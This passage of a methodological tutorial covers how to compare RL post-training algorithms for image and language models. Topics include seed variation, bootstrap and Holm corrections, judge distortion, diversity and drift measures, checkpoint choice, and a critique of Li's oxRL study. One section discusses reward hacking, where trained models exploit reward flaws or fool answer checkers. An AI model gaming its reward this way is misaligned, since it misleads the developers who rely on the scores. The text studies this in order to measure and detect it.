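| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The main experiment used seed 42, the most favourable of the three seeds to Cue-GRPO at both pass@1 and pass@256. On that seed alone, Cue-GRPO appears to improve both. Across all three seeds, it still leads at pass@256, by an average of 3.4 points instead of 4.4, but there is no clear difference at pass@1.

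### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher draws a new set of scores from the observed ones, allowing repeats, computes the average, and does this thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of those averages is the 95% confidence interval.

The meaning of the interval depends on what the researcher resamples. Resampling only the test questions shows how the scores of these particular trained models might change with other questions. To draw conclusions about the algorithm, the researcher has to resample whole training runs, and can then resample questions within them.

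The bootstrap works badly with very few runs. For the Greek scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, the bootstrap interval for the mean is 68.7 to 76.4. It cannot be wider because no resampled average can fall outside the observed range. A t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from three runs, is 62.9 to 84.7. With ten runs, the bootstrap is more reasonable, though its interval still tends to be slightly too narrow.

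The t-interval is weak here because it assumes that scores cluster around one value. When most runs finish normally and a few collapse, the average describes neither group, and reporting the number of collapsed runs alongside the scores of the rest is more informative. An experiment with few seeds may contain no collapses at all. If an algorithm collapses in one run out of ten, 73% of three-run experiments will contain no collapse, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

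### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of eight algorithms takes 28 tests. If all eight were equally good, testing at the 5% level would produce about 1.4 false positives on average. Repeating the tests on five benchmarks would raise the average to seven.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 28 pairs, each $p$-value has to be below 0.0018. This makes real differences harder to detect. With ten runs per algorithm and a spread of 2 points, the smallest detectable difference rises from 2.6 points to about 4.1.

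Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and always finds at least as many significant results. It sorts the $p$-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose four tests give $p$-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Under Bonferroni, only the first is significant, because the threshold for each test is 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Under Holm, the second is also significant, because 0.015 is below 0.05/3, and the procedure stops at the third, because 0.03 is above 0.05/2.

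Running fewer tests also helps. Comparing seven new algorithms with one baseline takes seven tests instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and choosing one main benchmark beforehand avoids repeating these tests on every benchmark.

### Fixing the plan in advance

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the researcher counts every test, including those left out of the paper. Writing down the plan before training makes it possible to check that count. The plan should name the main score, the checkpoint to evaluate, the number of seeds and the statistical test.

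A comparison should also have a rule for handling failed runs. Dropping seed 43 from the Greek experiment would raise the average from 73.8% to 76.3%, and researchers can easily find a technical reason to exclude a bad run after seeing its score. A safer rule is to exclude runs only for faults unrelated to the algorithm, such as a broken machine, and to replace them the same way for every algorithm.

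Another mistake is to add seeds until a result becomes significant. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first $p$-value below 0.05 raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Researchers who want to be able to stop early can use a stricter threshold at each check, as in medical trials.

Before the test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos registered a prediction that choosing training examples with well-structured reasoning would beat a random choice by more than 2 points. The selected examples gave 69.5% and the random ones 69.0%. Without the registered prediction, they could easily have reported the half-point gain as a small success.

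## Scoring the trained models

Repeated runs and a fixed plan protect a comparison against chance, but not against a score that favours one algorithm, because every seed then has the same error. The reward that both algorithms trained on is a poor score for ranking them, even though every run records it.

### Why the training reward can't rank algorithms

A reward only approximates what developers want, so some outputs score higher than they should. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common even when their scores are too high, and an algorithm that is better at raising the reward also gains more from these scoring errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a rising reward together with a falling independent measure of the task as a sign of over-optimisation. Reward hacking is a broader and more common term, and also covers tricks that raise the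 reward without making the output worse.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose 90% of a base model's outputs are ordinary, 9.9% are good, and 0.1% contain a trick that exploits the reward. The reward equals the true value for ordinary outputs (0) and good ones (1), but tricks earn 2 and are worth 0. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the following shares.

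| β | Ordinary (%) | Good (%) | Trick (%) | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76.5 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 53.4 | 43.4 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 9.7 | 58.2 | 32.1 | 1.22 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 99.6 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A smaller β here represents an algorithm that optimises harder. If algorithm A reaches the fourth row and algorithm B reaches the last, B gets a much higher reward, but nearly all of its outputs are worthless.

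Experiments show the same rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators so they could measure the true reward. As the policy moved away from the base model, the true reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the damage comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring outputs, as with the trick in the example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and similar offline algorithms also get worse at high KL. A more accurate reward does not fully solve the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites evidence that models still learn to fool the more accurate checkers of mathematical answers.

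In image models, people can often see the damage. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists artifacts and oversaturated colours that appear late in training while the reward is still rising. *GARDO* (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on the preference model HPSv2 and found that Flow-GRPO's images gained unnecessary or unwanted details. *GARDO* therefore also compares methods on rewards not used in training.

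A comparison should report at least five other things beside the reward.

| Report | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A judge unlike the reward | A vision-language model if the reward was a detector | A model from another family, or an exact check |
| A human check | Blind ratings of images for the same prompts | Blind ratings of answers to the same prompts |
| Diversity | Distance between images for one prompt | Number of approaches among correct answers |
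| Drift from the base model | KL divergence and changes of style | KL divergence and readability of the reasoning |
| Abilities that should not change | Image quality, and prompts the base model already handled | For example, chat and coding after training on mathematics |

For image models, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts common rewards into those that measure appeal (such as PickScore, HPS and DeQA), those that measure whether the image matches the prompt, and one that combines the two. Scoring a model trained on PickScore requires at least one reward that measures prompt matching, because HPS may well share PickScore's biases.

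### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge can distort a comparison without favouring either model. Suppose model A's answer is truly better than model B's on 60% of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time. A wins when its answer is better and the judge is right, or when its answer is worse and the judge is wrong:

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

The judge's errors pull the win rate towards 50%. If the judge is right with probability $a$, the measured lead over 50% is $2a-1$ times the true lead, which here reduces 10 points to 4. With 200 prompts, a win rate of 54% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so this result would be hard to distinguish from a tie. Detecting A's advantage with 80% probability takes about 200 prompts with a perfect judge and about 1,200 with this one.

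Spangher and colleagues' ranking of RLHF algorithms used 200 prompts and a judge with about this accuracy. If the judge's errors didn't depend on which model wrote the answer, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of the time. GRPO won 75% on summaries, which could be chance, since the standard error is about 3 points. Otherwise, the judge was more accurate than usual on these pairs or favoured something in GRPO's style.

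More prompts reduce the effect of chance, but they can't remove a bias towards one model's outputs. When a judge marks single outputs as correct or wrong, the score it gives a model is

$$m = q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

where $q$ is the true share of correct outputs, $s$ is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and $f$ is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. If $s$ or $f$ differs between two models, the judge can exaggerate a gap, hide it or create one.

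### One trained image against the best of sixteen

Bhatnagar (2026) measured these error rates in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, which compares training SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO to generating 16 images with the untrained model and keeping the best one. Bhatnagar used 398 new GenEval-style prompts and the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, which had trained on the GenEval reward.

InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model, picked the best of the 16 images. Two other judges, Qwen3-VL-8B and an object detector that applied GenEval's rules, then decided whether an image was correct. Qwen3-VL-8B is a vision-language model from a different family than InternVL3.5-8B, though both contain a Qwen3 language model. Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote down a single primary test, in which an image was correct only if both judges passed it.

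In that test, one image from a trained model was correct for 68.0% of prompts, compared with 58.8% for the best of 16 and 41.2% for a single image from the untrained model. The trained model's lead over the best of 16 was 9.3 points (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). It was 9.6 points when scored by the detector alone, but the best of 16 led by 2.0 points when scored by the vision-language judge.

Bhatnagar then asked people to judge the images without knowing which model had made them. Their judgments showed a gap of 5.5 points on one set of images and 6.5 points on a second. The next table shows the first set scored in four ways.

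| Judged by | Best of 16 (%) | One trained image (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 | −5.5 |
| Detector | 59.5 | 70.4 | −10.8 |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1 | 76.6 | +0.5 |
| Both judges must pass | 58.0 | 68.1 | −10.1 |

The gap nearly doubled when the detector scored the models and disappeared when the vision-language judge did. Each judge made the following errors, taking the human labels as correct.

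| Share of images passed (%) | Correct, best of 16 | Correct, trained | Wrong, best of 16 | Wrong, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 78.9 | 89.7 | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| Vision-language judge | 95.0 | 95.0 | 34.7 | 18.8 |

The formula for $m$ reproduces the scores. For the vision-language judge, the best of 16 gets 0.704 × 0.950 + 0.296 × 0.347 = 0.771, and the trained model gets 0.759 × 0.950 + 0.241 × 0.188 = 0.766. The judge passed too many wrong images from the best of 16, probably because a similar model had picked them, and vision-language models often accept the same images.

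The detector had the opposite problem: it rejected correct images more often when they came from the untrained model. Most of the difference came from prompts about colour, where the detector used the same colour classifier as the reward that Flow-GRPO trained on. A difference remained when Bhatnagar replaced that classifier, so sharing it was only part of the cause. The official GenEval code also rejected more of the untrained model's correct images, so published GenEval gains may be somewhat too large.

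These human checks compared a trained model with a selection method. If two algorithms train on the same reward, a judge similar to that reward may inflate both scores, and part of the bias would then cancel in the comparison. But the inflation is likely to be larger for the algorithm that has adapted more to the reward.

The human evidence also has limits. Two researchers made nearly all the labels, and most images got only one label. The human checks were not in the original plan, although the second check had its own plan before anyone drew its images. The original plan did include a human comparison on 80 prompts, which gave a gap of 1.3 points, with an interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. Even with all 398 prompts, the interval was almost 5 points either way, so an 80-prompt check is too small to settle a close comparison.

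The average gap also combines two different results. In the first human check, the trained model led by 36.7 points on the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object left of another. On the other 319 prompts, the best of 16 led by 2.2 points, which could be chance. If half the prompts had asked for a position, the overall gap would have been about 17 points instead of 5.5. The best of 16 also takes about 16 times as much compute per prompt as the trained model, so 1,000 GPU-hours of training reduce total compute after about 134,000 prompts.

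### The same images under twenty judge settings

*Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the images fixed and changed only the judge. Two models, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, generated the 6,240 images from prompts that asked for an exact number of things, such as four chairs or a dresser with six drawers. People labelled every image. Five open vision-language models then judged 2,280 of the images under four protocols, which varied whether the judge was given worked examples and whether it could reject an image as impossible to count.

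People scored Qwen-Image 25.4 points above FLUX.2-dev. All 20 combinations of judge and protocol shrank that difference, by between 7.5 and 25.0 points. Li and colleagues call the change the distortion:

$$D = [A(g_1) - A(g_2)] - [H(g_1) - H(g_2)]$$

where $A$ is the automatic score, $H$ the human score, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the two generators. A judge can have a good average score and still a large distortion. One setting of Gemma 4 was within 3 points of people when averaged over all the images, but it found almost no difference between the generators (0.4 points). Even the setting that agreed best with people on individual images reduced the difference to 16.3 points.

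People scored a third generator, Z-Image, above FLUX.2-dev (71.3% to 66.6%), but FLUX.2-dev scored 3.1 to 6.4 points higher than Z-Image under all four protocols that Li and colleagues tested. The judge scored Z-Image accurately but FLUX.2-dev too high, probably because FLUX.2-dev often drew several signal heads on one traffic-light pole. People rejected most of those images, while several of the automatic judges counted the lights and accepted the images.

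The reversal depends on these prompts. Removing the traffic lights changes both the human and the automatic rankings, and the human ranking is uncertain across a wider range of counting prompts. The three generators were also built separately. Two checkpoints trained from the same base model probably make more similar mistakes, although the differences between them are usually smaller too.

Stronger judges helped less than one might expect. On clover images in which people could count the leaflets, GPT-5.5 counted them correctly only 60% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 only 57%. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a "verifier selection card" with every automatic score. The card gives the judge's version, prompt, examples and scoring rule, the judge's agreement with people on individual images, and the distortion for each comparison of interest. If the uncertainty in $D$ is larger than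 the comparison can tolerate, they advise calling the result unresolved.

The scoring rule can change the measured gain even when the detector and the images stay the same. GenEval's official rule accepts an image with at least the requested number of objects, while the Flow-GRPO reward is highest only for the exact number. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) applied both rules to the same images. With training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.94 under the official rule, a gain of 0.30, and from 0.51 to 0.91 under the exact-count rule, a gain of 0.40. The gain was larger under the exact-count rule because training had taught the model to stop drawing extra objects.

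### Small mathematics tests

A program can check a language model's final answer to a mathematics problem, but many papers have used very small tests. AIME 2024, a popular competition set, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to the score.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, scored nine models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest variation on AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). The 15-point figure is probably the range of scores across seeds rather than their standard deviation, because random sampling on 30 independently answered problems can produce a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, and most standard deviations in their main results for these two tests are between 2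 and 7. This variation comes from scoring one finished checkpoint, so it adds to the variation between training runs.

Other details of the evaluation also affected scores. The same model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters with different GPUs. Changing the sampling temperature changed scores by up to 15 points. One model scored 22.2 with one evaluation library and 17.7 with another, while a second model scored 26.6 with both. A length limit can also cut off a solution before the final answer, and a strict answer checker may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

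Hochlehnert and colleagues then rescored published models with one library on the same type of machine, using ten seeds for the smallest tests. Several of these models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before RL | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
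| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. The Open-RS models' developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests, but these disappeared. Reinforcement learning did still improve models that started from a base model without that earlier training. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 problems.

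Running more seeds gives a more precise score on the same 30 AIME problems, but it doesn't measure whether the model improved on other problems. For example, STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024 when averaged over ten seeds. This is about 2.6 standard errors, so random sampling of answers is an unlikely explanation. But on AIME 2025 it gained only 1.7 points.

These results describe the field in April 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues also concluded that supervised fine-tuning generalised better than reinforcement learning. But the models they compared had different starting checkpoints and training data, so scoring them in the same way does not make this a controlled comparison of training methods.

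### Measuring diversity

Training can raise the chance that one output is right while making the outputs less diverse. For image models, a common measure of diversity is the average distance between images generated for the same prompt. A network such as DINOv2 turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, and the distance is calculated between these lists. Zhang and Liu generated eight images for each of 200 prompts and found that Flow-GRPO reduced this distance from 0.36 to 0.24.

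Part of that fall is an improvement, because images can be wrong in many ways, so producing fewer wrong ones reduces variety. Comparing only correct images is fairer, and Bhatnagar reports that even these were more alike after training. By that study's measure, 32 images for a prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different ones before training and 3.1 after.

Another approach is to ask whether the model can still solve a problem when it has many tries. If $m$ of $n$ outputs are correct, an unbiased estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, is

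$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 8 correct images out of 32, the chance that a single image is correct (pass@1) is 0.25, and the chance that at least one of four is correct (pass@4) is 0.70. Zhang and Liu used pass@k to separate two kinds of gain. On four of GenEval's six skills, including counting, the base model needed 4 to 10 tries to match one try by the trained model, and pass@32 hardly changed with training. On spatial relations, pass@32 rose from 0.69 to 1.00, and the base model could not match one try by the trained model even with 128 tries. The average across the benchmark was 31 tries, which is not representative of any of the six skills. Zhang and Liu scored the images with the same detector used for the training reward, but Bhatnagar's human checks also found the largest gain on positions.

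For language models, Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent fall in pass@5 or pass@10 after reinforcement learning. But pass@k doesn't show whether the correct solutions differ from one another. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted the different approaches, such as algebra and geometry, among 16 correct solutions to the same problem. GPT-5.2 sorted the solutions by approach and matched human labels on 85% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 80%.

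Two tested algorithms, DQO and DIVER, are designed to preserve diversity. DQO rewards solutions whose numerical representations are far apart, and DIVER rewards differences in either wording or equations.

| Training | Approaches, 3B model | Approaches, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

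Every algorithm reduced the number of approaches, and on the larger model, both diversity-preserving algorithms did worse than plain GRPO. DIVER maintained the kind of diversity it rewarded, but about 81% of its later gain in varied wording came from solutions that used the same approach. DIVER would have looked successful in a paper that measured diversity only by wording.

Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding the number of approaches directly, with a Qwen model as the judge during training. The number of approaches fell 18% by the Qwen model's count but 38% by GPT-5.2's, to fewer than plain GRPO had kept. This is further evidence that the judge used in training shouldn't be the only one used for scoring, even when the score is meant to measure diversity.

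### Drift and lost abilities

KL divergence from the base model is the usual measure of drift, and a paper should state its unit, because some training logs record the average per token rather than the total for an answer. An average of 0.007 per token adds up to about 2 over a 300-token answer. For comparison, picking the best of $n$ outputs produces a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16.

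A low KL does not guarantee good outputs. Wahi points out that a model needs to change only slightly to exploit a fault in the reward if the base model already produces the exploit fairly often. In 2025, while introducing its own method, DDRL, NVIDIA found unrealistic noise textures in videos from late checkpoints, even though it used a much larger KL coefficient and the KL divergence stayed stable.

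The Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained on GenEval without a KL penalty lost variety, as the PickScore one did, and gave every image the same pale background. It still scored 0.92 on Zhang and Liu's exact rule, slightly above the 0.91 of the version with the penalty. But its success rate fell more than 0.1 below the base model's on ten of the 553 prompts, compared with one prompt for the version with the penalty. For "a white sandwich", the success rate was 0.28 for the base model, 0.84 with the penalty and 0.03 without it. Reporting how many prompts got worse shows these losses and requires no extra images.

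Training on one quality can also damage another. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) introduces Adv-GRPO, which updates its reward during training to make it harder to exploit. Human raters preferred Adv-GRPO's images to Flow-GRPO's on quality in 70% of comparisons when the reward was PickScore, and on aesthetics in 85.3% when the reward was text rendering. Even so, the model trained on PickScore tended to lose image quality, and the one trained on text rendering lost a little in aesthetics. A comparison should therefore test at least one thing that training was not supposed to change, with the base and trained models at the same guidance setting.

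### Choosing the checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and the ranking of algorithms can depend on which checkpoints researchers score. The checkpoint with the highest training reward can be the worst choice. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal reasoning with GRPO and tested three early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions.

| Step | Training reward | True accuracy |
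|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The checkpoint with the highest reward had the lowest accuracy. By the end of training, the model used more citations and legal jargon and wrote answers 86 words longer on average. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

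Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score favours whichever algorithm saved more checkpoints, since each one is another chance of a lucky score. It is safer to choose on a separate validation set, with the same number of candidates for each algorithm, and then score the chosen checkpoint once on the test set. Using the last checkpoint of every run also avoids this bias, but it penalises an algorithm that peaks early and then gets worse.

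When studying an algorithm's side effects, it helps to compare checkpoints with equal task scores. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics with both methods, using five seeds each. To measure readability, they gave part of the reasoning to three other language models, without the original question, and counted how often those models guessed the trained model's eventual answer.

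The two methods reached different accuracies, so a difference in readability could have reflected a difference in skill. On a Llama model, fine-tuning reached 32% and reinforcement learning 23%, while on a Qwen model reinforcement learning led by 79% to 63%. To control for this, Sullivan and Koller also took the checkpoint from the more accurate method's run that came closest to the other method's validation score. The table gives the readability of reinforcement learning minus that of fine-tuning, summed over different lengths of partial reasoning, so a negative number means that the reasoning of the model trained with reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

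| Checkpoints compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Closest in accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Matching accuracy hardly changed the result, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain why the Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was less readable. Qwen showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller suggest that this is because it could solve many of the problems before training and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer.

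The matching was approximate because the validation set had only 128 problems. At 23% accuracy, each checkpoint's score has a standard error of 3.7 points, so two checkpoints that appear equal could easily differ by 5 points. A larger validation set would make the match closer without further training.

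## Checking a published comparison step by step

A reader can run many of these checks on a published comparison without training any models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Xiaoyi Li, March 2026) is a good paper to practise on because it is ambitious and unusually open. Li reports many scores for each seed, describes a bug in the study's code, and released the code, settings and raw evaluation outputs.

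### Li's case

Li built oxRL, a library that offers 51 algorithms in one framework. That count is slightly inflated because it includes two other names for the library's version of GRPO, as well as continued pretraining, distillation and reward-model training, which aren't really alternatives to the rest. The study compares 24 of the 51 in about 240 training runs, which took about 235 GPU-hours including evaluation.

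All the runs started from chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters and trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The main comparison covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT), four preference losses and three online algorithms, of which SGRPO, the library's version of GRPO, did best. Among the preference losses, KTO needs only answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. SimPO has no reference model and compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token.

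| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | not run | not run |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.0 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 16.5 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

Li draws four main conclusions.

- The best algorithm depends on the size of the model. SimPO is the worst at 1.5B and the best at 7B, and the order of the other offline methods nearly reverses too.
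- Changing the DPO loss hardly helps. Among 20 variants, each trained with five seeds at 1.5B, none was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse.
- The choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. At 1.5B, the gap between the best and worst algorithm was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.47 points on the average of three general reasoning tests.
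- Model size is worth about 50 points and the loss about one.

Li compares the second result with Lucic and colleagues' finding that most GAN variants were no better than the original. If all four conclusions held, most work on new preference losses would be wasted.

### The seeds that did nothing

The offline runs originally gave identical scores with different seeds. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored 51.18% with all three seeds. oxRL shuffled its training data with a PyTorch component whose seed defaults to 0, and it never passed its own seed to that component. Li found and fixed the bug, then retrained all five offline algorithms at 1.5B.

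| GSM8K accuracy at 1.5B (%) | Before the repair | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 |

The order of the averages did not change, which is good evidence for the 1.5B ranking under these settings. SGRPO's lead over SFT is also convincing, at 3.6 points with a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 5.1. But the original DPO and SimPO scores were higher than any of their repaired scores, by up to 6.6 points for SimPO, so one unrepaired run can be far from the average.

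The repair covers much less of the study at other sizes. At 3B, Li lists two seeds for DPO and one each for SFT, KTO and SimPO. The seed-42 scores for DPO and SimPO are 16.45 and 6.90, the same as before the repair. No repaired run at 1.5B reproduced its old score, so these two scores may come from the old runs. Li also writes that SimPO stays below the untrained 3B model "regardless of seed", although the table contains only one seed for SimPO at 3B.

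Li didn't rerun the 7B models. Each algorithm had two runs at that size, but they were identical, so SimPO's rise to first place is based on one run. Running all five algorithms at 7B with three repaired seeds each would take about 90 GPU-hours, or $270 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour.

In the 20-variant experiment, Li reports that 12 variants ended with byte-identical losses on all five seeds, which suggests that the seed had no effect on their training. Yet every variant's accuracy varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 5.1 points, even though Li always scored the most probable answer. SimPO's average of 38.2% is close to the repaired 38.7% and far from the old 43.4%, so the data order probably did vary, but then the losses should have differed too. Until someone explains this discrepancy, it isn't clear how many of the runs were independent.

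### What five seeds could detect

Suppose all five seeds were independent. Li states that they give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, which Li equates with $d = 0.8$. Here $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation between runs, so one point equals $d = 0.8$ only if the standard deviation is 1.25 points. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points, so $d = 0.8$ corresponds to a difference of 1.8 points.

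The 80% is also wrong. The 20 variants include DPO, so there were 19 comparisons with DPO. Li's Bonferroni correction therefore lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. A standard two-sample t-test with five runs in each group has the following power.

| Threshold | Chance of detecting $d = 0.8$ | $d$ needed for an 80% chance | In points, with DPO's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 2.0 | 4.6 |
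| 0.0026 | 2% | 3.4 | 7.7 |

Reaching 80% power at $d = 0.8$ would take 26 seeds per algorithm without the correction and about 49 with it. So "no significant winner" is good evidence against a variant that beats DPO by eight or more points, but weak evidence against one that beats it by two or three. The Hinge variant averaged only 0.1 points above DPO, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3 points worse to 3.5 points better.

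ORPO averaged 53.9%, which is 4.1 points above DPO ($p = 0.013$). The 95% interval for this lead is about 1.3 to 6.9 points, or about −2 to +10 after correcting for 19 comparisons. If the true lead were 4.1 points and the runs varied as much as these did, a comparison with five seeds would pass the corrected threshold less than half the time. But luck has probably inflated ORPO's lead, since it came first out of 19.

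Results from outside Li's experiment give some reason to take ORPO seriously. ORPO combines a preference term with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen tested ORPO and other preference losses on four models trained on chat data. Most of the losses clearly lowered GSM8K accuracy on at least one model. ORPO raised it on two models and lowered it by about four points on the other two, and they suggest that its fine-tuning term protects it. DPOP, which came second in Li's experiment, also tries to stop the preferred answer from becoming less probable. This pattern was noticed after the fact, but testing it with ten new seeds each of ORPO and DPO would take only about seven GPU-hours. As a single planned comparison, those runs could detect a gap of about two points.

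Li concedes that tuning each variant might recover some of the gap, but uses the same numbers to argue that this is unlikely to change the conclusion, since there are no significant winners and the top-ranked variant has a $d$ above 2. A $d$ above 2 that fails to reach significance points to too few seeds and isn't evidence that the variant makes no difference.

### SimPO's settings

Li trained each DPO variant with what the paper calls its published default settings, on the grounds that practitioners do the same and that tuning 20 variants would take too many runs. That is a defensible rule, but SimPO didn't get its published settings. Its loss on a pair of answers is

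$$-\log \sigma(\beta m - \gamma)$$

where $m$ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss aims for a margin of at least $m = \gamma/\beta$.

| Source | β | γ | Target margin γ/β | Preferred tokens more probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's study | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 148 |
| *SimPO*, four models | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.12 to 0.8 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
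| PyTorch's *SimPOLoss* default | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

A β of 0.1 is normal for DPO but very small for a loss that averages over tokens, such as SimPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, SimPO's best β was 20.

The wrong β also changes when SimPO's push to separate a pair of answers weakens. That push is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta m)$. Suppose training has made the preferred answer's tokens 20 times as probable as the rejected one's, so $m = 3$. With Li's settings, the push still has 88% of its initial strength. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, which the *SimPO* paper used for one of its Llama models, it has less than 1%. Li's version keeps driving apart answers that are already far apart. Right and wrong solutions to a word problem share most of their text, so this could easily damage the model.

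Li lists β = 0.1 only for the main comparison, but SimPO scored almost the same in the 20-variant experiment, so that experiment probably used the same settings. The significant result is therefore that SimPO with β = 0.1 is worse than DPO. SimPO may still be worse with a sensible β. In the *SimPO* paper's tests, tuned SimPO lowered GSM8K accuracy on all four models, from 68.7% to 50.7% in the worst case. But it was at most about seven points behind DPO in those tests, compared with 11.5 in Li's experiment. Running five seeds of SimPO with β = 2 at 1.5B would take little more than one GPU-hour.

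The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for every algorithm at every size. In the main comparison, Li trained all the weights of models up to 3B but used LoRA at 7B. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, partly because one of its two matrices normally starts at zero, so early updates barely change the model. A rate that suits the 1.5B runs may therefore be too low for the 7B ones. SFT gained 23.2 points at 1.5B but only 0.6 at 7B, which is consistent with too low a rate, although the 7B model also had less room to improve. A low rate could also limit the damage from a loss with badly chosen settings, so slower training might partly explain SimPO's rise from last to first.

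### How the scorer read the answers

Li scored every GSM8K answer with both strict and flexible matching. Strict matching normally requires the answer in a fixed format. For example, the scorer in XTuner, another library, requires four hash marks followed by a number. Flexible matching takes the last number in the text. The headline results use strict matching.

| Model | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
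|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 10.7 | 62.9 |
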